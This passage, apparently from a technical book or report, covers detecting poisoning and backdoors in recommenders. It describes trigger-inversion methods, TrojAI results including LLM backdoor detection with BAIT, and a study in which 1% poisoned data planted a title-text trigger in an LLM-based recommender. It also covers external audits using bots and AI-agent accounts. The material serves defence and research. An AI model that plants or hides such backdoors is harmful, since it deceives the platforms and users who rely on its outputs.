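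For each of these pairs, the platform can compare the effect of i on t with the effects of similar items on t. If one chart hit lifts an obscure song far more than 20 other hits with much the same audience do, the platform has reason to suspect the accounts whose profiles contain both songs. For an obscure song there may be only a few dozen such accounts, and the platform can retrain the model without them to measure their effect as a group.

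Counting how often two items occur together would find many of the same pairs without any test profiles. But the counts miss links that run through a third item, and they don't show whether a link affects the recommendations.

### Trigger inversion in classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers have a well-developed method for finding unknown triggers, called trigger inversion. It starts from a trained model that may contain a backdoor. The tester doesn't know which mark activates it or which label the attacker chose. For each label c, the method searches for the change δ that minimizes

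average loss(x + δ, c) + μ · size(δ)

The average is over a set of clean images x, and the loss is low when the model assigns label c to the altered image. The constant μ sets the penalty for large changes. Making the model label every image "stop sign" normally takes a large change. If a small patch is enough for one label, and every other label needs a much larger one, the model probably has a backdoor.

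The search changes the pixels in small steps, following the gradient of the loss. Words can't be changed in small steps, so PICCOLO, a method from Purdue University and partner institutions, replaces the unknown word with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. It adjusts the weights to identify likely trigger words, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them.

TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested such methods in a series of competitions from 2020 onwards. Teams submitted detectors to find the backdoored models in a hidden collection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach. It gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. The table shows AUCs for some of these rounds. The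 AUC is now the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. A dash means the report lists no result for that team.

| Models tested | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of texts, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
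| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The perfect scores in the last row may not carry over to other kinds of backdoor. They come from BAIT, Purdue's method for language models, which searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. In a backdoored model, each word of that text strongly predicts the next, so once the first word is there, the rest tends to follow even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every possible first word. This works when the backdoor produces a fixed text. According to the report, traditional detection methods cannot detect triggers based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

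Reese and colleagues also tested the four best detectors from that round on 12 models with weaker backdoors, in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. All four had scored 1.00 in the competition, but in the worst case the score fell to roughly that of random guessing. In a question-answering round, however, weak backdoors lowered the detectors' AUC by a median of less than 0.05.

False alarms persisted throughout the programme. Clean models also learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a search for triggers finds these too. One remedy, Ex-Ray, identifies the features that normally distinguish two classes. If a suspected trigger uses much the same features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one earlier scanner by 17–41%.

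Trigger inversion also assumes that the trigger is small and always the same, and it can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same label. It can also take a lot of computing. Some existing scanners would have averaged 50 hours per object-detection model in a round that allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team reduced this to a few hundred seconds with a method designed for the task. Such redesigns were often necessary because methods that worked for images tended to fail for text.

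### What is different about recommenders

Items in a profile are discrete, like words. This hardly matters for a single trigger item, since the tester can try them all. It matters if the backdoor needs a combination, because a catalogue of 10,000 items contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples, each with thousands of possible targets. A tester could borrow PICCOLO's approach by putting a weighted mixture of all items into the test profile and adjusting the weights to raise the target's score. The result would still have to correspond to real items, and it is unclear how well this would work on a recommender.

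The number of possible targets is a bigger problem. The search has to be repeated for each one, so a classifier with ten labels needs ten searches and a recommender with 10,000 items needs 10,000. BAIT avoids searching for triggers by looking for the target directly, but in a recommender, an item that many different user histories lead to is usually just popular.

The most serious difficulty may be telling a planted trigger from an honest association between items. If a small patch makes an image classifier label any image a stop sign, the classifier is clearly at fault. In a recommender, though, one film can properly change a whole list of recommendations, because someone who has just watched the first part of a trilogy may well want the second. Ex-Ray can compare a suspected trigger with clean examples of both classes, but a platform often has no comparable set of honest ratings for an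 obscure song, and some of the ratings it has may be fake.

An attack on a recommender can also succeed while reaching only a small share of users. An image backdoor that worked 1% of the time would usually be a failure, but 1% of a music service's listeners can be a large audience. This makes the poor results on some weak backdoors in TrojAI particularly relevant to recommenders.

A trigger can also be text in an item's title rather than an item in a profile. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) studied recommenders in which a language model reads item titles. Poisoned examples made up 1% of the training data and taught the model to recommend any item whose title contained a certain text. The attack worked in at least 95.7% of tests on one recommender. Accuracy on normal titles fell below that of the clean model in only one of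 18 settings, from 47.5% to 46.7%. A tester could compare two versions of a title instead of two histories, but would have to guess the trigger text. The paper's defence, P-Scanner, uses a language model to inspect titles for text that doesn't belong there.

*Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that stays inactive until the attacker adds a particular fake user connected to the target items. Test profiles that differ in one item would not activate it, because the trigger is an account. A platform would also have to vary the users in the network.

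The model's internals might provide further evidence. In TrojAI, researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recognise from a language model's internal numbers when a backdoor was active. The best probes, one for each backdoor, had an average AUC of 0.935, and most of the signal was present by the fourth or fifth of the model's 32 layers. But training these probes required examples that contained the trigger, so they can't find an unknown trigger.

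Reading a model's internal numbers also doesn't remove a backdoor. The programme tested ways to correct a model by retraining or pruning parts of it, and Reese and colleagues conclude that none can guarantee complete removal. These experiments did not involve recommenders. In a recommender, an edit that weakens a false link between two songs might also weaken genuine links.

### How many queries a search needs

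A tester who sees only the final recommendations gets much less information from each test profile than one who sees every score. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, calculated how much this can matter for image classifiers. In their setting, the tester knows that the real model is one of H candidates, but not which one. Each query applies one possible trigger and returns the predicted label. The tester needs to find any trigger that works often enough, even if it isn't the attacker's original.

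Two collections of models can look equally difficult but require different numbers of queries. In one constructed pair, every trigger works on the corresponding models in both collections, and each query returns each label equally often across the collection. Yet the best strategy needs log₂(2H/3) queries for the easy collection and H/3 − 1 for the hard one (the second formula holds for H ≥ 12, and the two counts are equal at H = 12). The wrong labels halve the remaining models each time in the easy collection, while an unlucky answer in the hard one rules out only one model.

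If the tester learns only whether the trigger worked, both collections need H − 1 queries, because each failure rules out just one possibility. The table shows how quickly the numbers diverge.

| Possible models | Easy collection | Hard collection | Yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 12,288 | 13 | 4,095 | 12,287 |

Hwang and Seok confirmed the predictions with trained image classifiers for 12, 24 and 48 models. The last row comes from their formulas. The results show that a trigger's success rate is not enough to predict how hard it is to find. They are worst cases for specially constructed collections, so we can't use them to estimate how many queries a typical backdoor needs.

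An outsider who checks only whether t appears in a list is in a similar position to the tester who gets yes-or-no answers. But a test profile can hold many items, so 200 profiles of 50 items each can cover a catalogue of 10,000. If t appears in the list for one of these profiles, the tester can find a single trigger in about six more steps by repeatedly halving the set of items. This works only if the trigger still has its effect among 49 other items, and if none of those items would lead to t without the poisoning.

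### Bots that follow real people's histories

Auditors outside the platform have to build a test profile by using the service. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues did this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) to find out whether YouTube leads people to more partisan videos. This is hard to measure because a person's viewing depends on their own tastes as well as on the recommendations. Someone who watches many far-right videos may have looked for them.

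The researchers took real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans. For each history, four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account, the control, then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three chose from YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the first 30 there, and the third picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.

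The researchers compared the control with the other accounts to estimate how the person's own choices differ from what the recommender would have led them to. Identical accounts can still get different recommendations, so they repeated the experiment up to three times for each history. They used 125 histories and recorded 1,304 sequences of 120 videos, totaling about 641,000 minutes of viewing. They deliberately included 93 histories with a lot of far-right content, a type that made up only 1.12% of their full sample.

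On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the control watched. The gap was small for people who watched mostly centrist content and larger for heavy viewers of far-right videos. It was also larger for homepage recommendations than for the sidebar. This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not driving these viewers to extremes at the time. Because the results are averages, they don't rule out an effect on a few people or through a few videos.

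In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations largely disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the account had watched 30 or 120 far-right videos. The homepage changed more slowly, especially for accounts with the longer history. The effect of a trigger item may also fade, so an auditor looking for one would have to check the recommendations soon after the accounts watch it.

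The same design could test a single suspected trigger, with one account in each pair watching it and the other watching a neutral video. But the viewing time makes a wide search unrealistic, so an outsider needs a specific suspicion to start with. At the study's average of about four minutes per video, 100 pairs of accounts with 60-video histories need about 820 hours of viewing. Testing 500 possible triggers this way would take 47 years of viewing, although many accounts can run at once.

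### Accounts run by AI agents

Accounts that follow a fixed script or an old history can't react to what they see. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used language models to choose how accounts responded to posts. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on the day of the 2024 US presidential election. Each agent was given a written persona, including an age, location and political views. The agent then read posts and decided whether to like them, follow the author, read the replies or move on.

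Each of the 14 personas had 80 accounts. Some of each persona's accounts gave X a different age, gender or location, while the agent's instructions stayed the same. Any systematic difference between these accounts and the others should therefore come from how X uses that information. The accounts' histories soon diverge because the agents react to different posts, so the measured effect includes the feedback between the account and the recommender, unlike in paired test profiles, where the histories differ by only one item.

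The agents saw posts more than 200,000 times. X's recommended feed contained more toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning content than the chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. Changing the age, gender or location made little difference on average, but the effects varied between personas, sometimes in opposite directions. About twice as many effects were statistically significant as expected by chance.

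An average over all test profiles could hide the effect of a trigger item. If a chart hit promotes the target only to pop fans, and they make up a tenth of the test histories, the average effect is a tenth of the effect on pop fans. The tester should therefore also calculate the effect for each group of similar histories, although the extra comparisons increase the risk of chance findings.

### Hidden sponsorship and other explanations

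Real users can also work together to test a platform. Suppose a music service takes money to recommend certain songs and doesn't label them. One listener can't tell, because every recommender sometimes suggests songs the listener dislikes. A group can compare which recommendations its members liked. If people normally like 60% of the songs the service recommends, 30 listeners who all got the same song should produce about 18 likes. The chance of six or fewer is about one in 100,000, if their opinions are independent. Even if the group checks a thousand songs, it is very unlikely to see a result this poor for any song the service chose to suit its members.

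The test works because a sponsored song goes to people regardless of their tastes. It will miss a sponsored song that the listeners happen to like, and it can wrongly flag a new song that the service knows very little about. A song promoted by fake users could also fail the test, because their praise has made the recommender overestimate how much people will like it.

Every audit from outside has this ambiguity. If accounts that play a certain hit keep being recommended an obscure song, fake users may have linked the two, the platform may be promoting the song, or people who like the hit may really like the song too. All three can produce the same lists for the same test profiles. Running more accounts would measure the pattern more precisely but wouldn't show what caused it. Even for the political content on X, the agents' results can't separate the platform's own ranking decisions from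 organised activity by other accounts.

Researchers need the platform's records to distinguish these causes. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers the right to request such data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks or the measures platforms take against them, and the Act requires platforms to consider deliberate manipulation through inauthentic use when they assess those risks. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets. Interaction records could show which accounts link a trigger to a target. Researchers would also have to retrain the recommender, or a good copy of it, to measure how those accounts affected other people's recommendations.

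## Telling manipulation from honest influence

If the seven accounts in the running example belonged to real fans of T, every removal test would give the same numbers as if one person had created all seven to promote the song. A large effect is a good reason to look more closely at a group, but it doesn't show bad faith.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Influence, as before, is the change that an account or group causes in other people's recommendations.

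Coordination means acting on a shared plan. Similar timing is evidence of coordination, but strangers may like the same song on the same evening because they all heard it in a film.

An account is inauthentic if it misleads the platform about who is behind it or what they think. For example, someone can use ten accounts to give their sincere opinion ten times, or a real person can press "like" on a song they hate.

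A group does harm if other users like their recommendations less than the ones they would have received without the group. Sellers of displaced items lose out too, but they would also lose out to an honest competitor.

These properties occur in almost any combination, as the table shows.

| Case | Influence | Coordination | Inauthenticity | Harm to other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reviewer with thousands of ratings | Often large | No | No | Possible |
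| Fans who agree to promote a song | Can be large for an obscure song | Yes | Real people, but some may not care for the song | Depends on whether others like it |
| Paid reviewer who likes the product | Usually small alone | Often, through the seller | Honest opinion, hidden sponsor | Possible if the seller pays only satisfied customers |
| Person who clicks to train their own feed | Usually small | No | Real person, misleading clicks | Usually small and unintended |
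| Fake account with accurate ratings | Can become large | Possible | Yes | None until the ratings change |

Prolific reviewers are a problem for any detector that looks for influence. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Robustness Impacts of Power User Attacks*, Seminario (2015) found that 5% or less of the users in film and music datasets could significantly affect other people's predictions and top-N lists. He also generated synthetic profiles that statistically resembled these influential users. Two of his methods for finding influential users also picked out a significant percentage of the synthetic profiles, so a list of the most influential accounts can contain both real users and fake ones. Honest ratings can also do harm, since the Siegen researchers improved some recommendations by removing real users.

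Paid reviewers can mislead people without lying. Suppose half of a product's customers like it, and ten customers post reviews, five good and five bad. The seller then pays 20 satisfied customers to post as well. Now 25 of the 30 reviews are good, and all 30 are sincere. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) cites research that put the price of hiring 100 real people to interact with a profile at about $0.80 to $3, and notes that platforms find such people harder to detect because their accounts are real.

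A fake account with accurate ratings would earn influence under the Influence Limiter like any other useful rater, and closing it would make recommendations slightly worse. The argument for closing it anyway is that its owner could later use that influence to promote something.

### Fans who work together

Real fans can do much of what fake users do. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated a fan campaign for a new song by a little-known artist. They used a public version of a playlist recommender that the streaming service Deezer had deployed, and trained it on nearly a million real Spotify playlists. Each simulated fan added the song to one existing playlist and changed nothing else.

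For small campaigns, the best place for the new song was right after the rarest song in the playlist. Few other playlists include a rare song, so a single addition can strongly affect what the recommender suggests after it. The table shows how often the recommender then suggested the new song for other people's playlists. The percentages are the published amplification figures multiplied by the size of the campaign.

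| Playlists changed | Song placed after the rarest song | Song placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.46% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.34% |
| 2,000 | 2.1% | 0.86% |

To find the rarest song, fans need to know how often each song appears in the training data. When Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used public stream counts instead, a campaign with 1,000 playlists had about half the effect.

The campaign did little harm to other listeners. Even when it covered more than 3% of playlists, less than 15% of the new song's recommendations displaced a relevant song. The losses were spread across songs of all popularity levels, and no single artist lost much.

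Nobody else's playlist contained the song, so retraining without the fans' additions would remove it from the recommendations. One person with 200 playlists could make the same changes and get the same result. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn of this misuse and point out that stars could use the method to get even more attention. To distinguish these cases, a platform needs to know who controls the playlists. Years of ordinary listening before the song came out would suggest real fans, unless someone had bought old accounts.

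A campaign can even improve recommendations. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) analyses a recommender that keeps only the strongest patterns in its data. If a minority's tastes form a weak pattern, the recommender discards it and shows these people popular items instead. Other users can strengthen the pattern by interacting with one of the minority's favourite items. The paper gives conditions under which this improves some people's recommendations and makes nobody's worse. The boost has to be strong enough for the recommender to keep the pattern, but not so strong that it classes the other users as members of the minority. The main proof assumes that the two groups like entirely different items.

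Another test used data from the book site Goodreads. A language model had to choose two of four young-adult books for each reader, who had really added two of the four to their shelf. The simulated campaign supported ten authors whom the model tended to overlook. Each participant shelved a new book by one of these authors and an older book by at least one of them. In 149 cases, the reader had really chosen the overlooked books and the alternatives were by very popular authors. The original model recommended the overlooked books in 47 of these cases. After the smallest version of the campaign, it recommended them in 145.

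The campaign was unrealistically large, with 80% of the readers of the most popular books taking part. Fedorova and colleagues report that overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2%, but they counted a recommendation as at least partly correct if one of the two books was right. Random guessing would meet that standard 83% of the time, so this measure could miss some harm to other readers. Even so, people with little personal interest in these books gave the model misleading data, and the books reached readers who wanted them. A rule against all coordinated or insincere behaviour would also forbid this kind of campaign.

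Such behaviour may be common. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. The sample was small and came from an online panel, so the figure is only a rough guide.

### People who train their own feeds

Many people also adapt their clicks to influence their own recommendations. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 657 people used a custom music player. Some learned that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons an average of 11.7 times in a session, and the second group 6.4 times. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so better recommendations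 can't explain the difference. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also used the buttons more, by 3.6 clicks on average.

Nearly half of the participants (47%) said they did something similar in everyday life. This figure is rough. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the written answers ten times, and they report a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

Some of the answers describe behaviour that a platform could easily mistake for fraud. One person had many YouTube accounts, so that links sent by a friend wouldn't affect their recommendations. Another clicked "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed. A third left playlists of one genre running for a day or two to get more recommendations in that genre. These people were trying to manage their own feeds, but their activity can still enter the training data and affect other people's recommendations,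 an effect Cen and colleagues didn't measure.

### From a measured effect to an accusation

A platform that closes the seven accounts because of a removal test is relying on more than the test result, which is that removing the accounts lowers T's exposure. To conclude that the account holders were attacking the recommender, it also has to assume that T didn't deserve that exposure and that they intended to produce it.

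The drop in T's exposure is the easiest part to establish, because repeated training runs and comparisons with other fans of A can show that it isn't noise. But removing an account also deletes everything else its owner did, which can affect T indirectly in a real recommender. The platform can check for this by deleting only the seven likes for T and keeping the rest of each profile. If T's exposure falls just as far, those likes caused the drop.

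The platform can test whether T deserved its place by showing T to 200 randomly chosen fans of A and showing B to another 200. If 60 people like T and 90 like B, the gap is 15 percentage points, about three times its standard error, so T was probably a worse choice for the average listener. If the two groups like their songs equally often, there is no sign of harm. Neither result shows who ran the seven accounts, because fake users may promote a song that is good anyway, and real people sometimes love songs that few others like.

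Intent needs evidence from outside the ratings. Bayes' rule gives the weight of a piece of evidence E:

odds of fake after E = odds of fake before E × P(E if fake) / P(E if honest)

A removal test is computed from the platform's records, so once the platform has weighed those records, the test has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that the group is fake. Timing can provide more evidence. Suppose that all seven people liked T within an hour, and that this happens in half of fake groups but only one in 50 comparable honest groups. The odds that the group is fake then rise by a factor of 25. But if a popular radio show had just played T, half of the honest groups might show the same burst, and the timing wouldn't change the odds.

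Account origin can provide stronger evidence. Seven accounts opened on the same device and paid for with the same card are unlikely to belong to seven strangers, though a family might share both. An invoice for the likes would be stronger still, as would the accounts' activity on a decoy item that the platform had paid a seller of fake likes to promote. The platform shouldn't multiply the weights of clues that have a common cause. A concert promotion could bring in new accounts and lead them all to like T on the same day, so the accounts' opening dates and the timing of their likes would together count as little more than one clue.

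To call a group's behaviour an attack, the platform needs both proof of intent and a rule that the group broke, such as one against rating the same item from several accounts or hiding a payment. Intent isn't enough because the fans in the playlist campaign intended to promote a song, and so does anyone who recommends one to their friends. The platform has to set the rule before it looks at the results, or it could call any campaign it dislikes manipulation.

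### Harm from real people pressing "Not Interested"

The study by De Toni and colleagues shows how real users could do harm without fake accounts. The recommenders it examines use the "Not Interested" button to limit how much unwanted content people see. The system predicts how likely each user is to reject each video and filters out videos above a risk threshold. This threshold is set from past data to keep the average share of rejected videos below a target. The system fills any gaps this leaves in a list with videos that the person has already watched and not rejected.

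Everyone shares the same threshold, so a few people who reject a lot of videos can tighten it for all. If K of the Q users in the past data act together, the expected share of unwanted videos for everyone else is at most

max(0, α − K/(Q + 1) · r)

where α is the target and r is the share of videos that the group rejects in its own lists. The group uses up part of the permitted total, so the system has to filter other people's lists more strictly than they want.

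A small group can have a large effect because hardly anyone uses the button. In data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, users rejected about 0.002% of videos on average. If 40 of 4,000 users each reject 1% of the videos they see, their rejections alone average 0.01% across all 4,000, five times the normal rate.

De Toni and colleagues simulated groups of up to 1% of users on the Kuaishou data, without retraining the recommender. In the worst case, a group of about 40 people who rejected at most 1% of their videos lowered a measure of ranking quality for other users by up to 20%. This seems to mean 20 points on a 100-point scale rather than a fifth of the original score, because the formula subtracts one score from the other. When the group rejected 10% of their videos, up to 80% of the videos recommended to other users were ones those users had already seen.

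These figures assume that the group knows the system's internal risk scores and rejects the videos that the system rates safest. When about eight people each rejected 10% of their videos, quality fell by about 10% if they knew the scores, but only about 2% if they instead rejected videos with many likes.

The group couldn't suppress a particular topic. Rejecting videos with one tag reduced that tag's exposure no more than rejecting the same number of random videos did, because the threshold depends on how many videos people reject, not which ones. This result might not hold if the platform also trained its ranking model on the rejections.

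The proposed remedy gives each user a separate threshold based only on their own rejections. Against the strongest attack, this raised ranking quality by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and cut repeated videos by about 99%. A person who rejects everything then affects only their own feed, and the platform doesn't need to find out why they do it. This matters because, as De Toni and colleagues point out, a few people who use the button a lot in good faith could do the same damage.

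This solution is harder to apply to promotion. A filter can work from one person's rejections alone, but collaborative filtering needs people to influence each other's recommendations. Separating users completely would stop fake accounts from promoting T, but it would also stop Anna from discovering a song through people with similar tastes.

### Judging accounts or limiting effects

A platform can try to remove inauthentic accounts, or it can limit harmful effects no matter who causes them. The best argument for removing inauthentic accounts is that people can follow the rule. Each person gets one voice, and fans may campaign as much as they like with their own accounts. The platform doesn't have to decide which songs deserve an audience. Closing accounts also makes an attacker pay for new ones, and it stops abuse that has nothing to do with recommendations, such as Michael Smith's royalty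 fraud.

This policy's main weakness is that the evidence is hard to get. Identity checks intrude on everyone's privacy, and real people who sell their likes can pass them. A strict rule against multiple accounts would also catch someone who keeps a separate account for a friend's links.

Limiting effects doesn't require the platform to determine what people intended. It works against hired reviewers as well as bots, and attackers can't evade it just by making their profiles look normal, because they still need the effect. Mistakes are also easier to reverse. If the platform counts each of the seven suspicious likes as half a like, T's total falls to 3.5, and B moves into first place with five. If the accounts turn out to be genuine, the platform restores their full weight, and T returns to first place after the next training run.

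Some evidence supports this gentler approach. Seminario tested a user-based recommender on film ratings and found that reducing the influence of powerful users protected the system better than removing them, and damaged its predictions less. A platform can also adjust items instead of accounts. *CoSimRec* (2026) simulates recommenders that lower an item's score for signs such as synchronised activity, near-duplicate content or low credibility. It measures how much each penalty reduces the reach of coordinated content and how many clicks the recommender loses.

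But limits on influence also hold back honest discoveries. Fans who all play a new album on its release day are synchronised too. A limit low enough to stop 200 fake playlists from promoting a song would also stop 200 real fans from promoting one, even if thousands of people would have enjoyed it. Such limits also favour items that are already popular, because those items don't depend on a small group of users.

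A removal test measures how much the recommender depends on a few accounts, so it can help decide how much weight to give them. It is a poor basis for closing them, because a real person whose account is wrongly closed loses their playlists, purchases and reputation. Closing accounts should require evidence about who controls them and what they did. If the platform limits the accounts' weight and a song they promoted turns out to please most people who hear it, the platform can lift the limit while it continues to investigate the accounts.

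### Wrongful removal, appeals and minority tastes

A detector based on influence is especially likely to mistake people with unusual tastes for manipulators. One rating affects recommendations of an obscure song far more than those of a popular one, and a song's first honest fan has as much influence as its first fake one.

The platform can reduce this bias by comparing the seven fans of T with fans of other equally obscure songs. When it tests whether T deserved its exposure, it should also check whether the average hides a group who like T. Suppose that a tenth of the people who like A also enjoy T's genre. If 80% of this group like T and 10% of the others do, the average is 17%, and T looks like a bad recommendation. Removing T from everyone's list would then deprive this group of a song they would probably have liked.

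Wrongful removals can also harm people whose accounts remain open. If a recommender keeps only the strongest patterns in its data, as in the analysis by Fedorova and colleagues, closing a few genuine accounts could push a minority's tastes below the cut-off. The rest of that minority would then get more mainstream recommendations. They might click on these because they see little else, which would make their tastes even harder to learn.

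Appeals correct only some of these mistakes. Suppose a platform closes 1,000 accounts, 400 of which belong to honest users. If 40% of the honest users appeal and reviewers decide 90% of their cases correctly, 144 people get their accounts back and 256 don't. A platform that counts only successful appeals will therefore greatly underestimate its mistakes. Since false positives can easily outnumber fake users on a large platform, it needs good evidence before closing accounts, even if its appeals process is generous.

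An honest fan can't refute the result of a removal test, because their data really did affect the recommendations, so a fair appeal has to be about whether they broke a rule. The platform could tell the account holder which activity it objects to and let them provide a purchase record, an explanation for a shared device or a link to a public fan campaign. It may have to keep exact thresholds secret, since attackers can appeal too and would use what they learn to make their next accounts harder to detect.

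Reducing an account's weight is a milder penalty, but it is easier to impose without telling anyone. People notice when they can't log in, whereas the seven fans of T would probably never find out that their likes now count for half. They could object only if the platform notified them, and an attacker would get the same notice.
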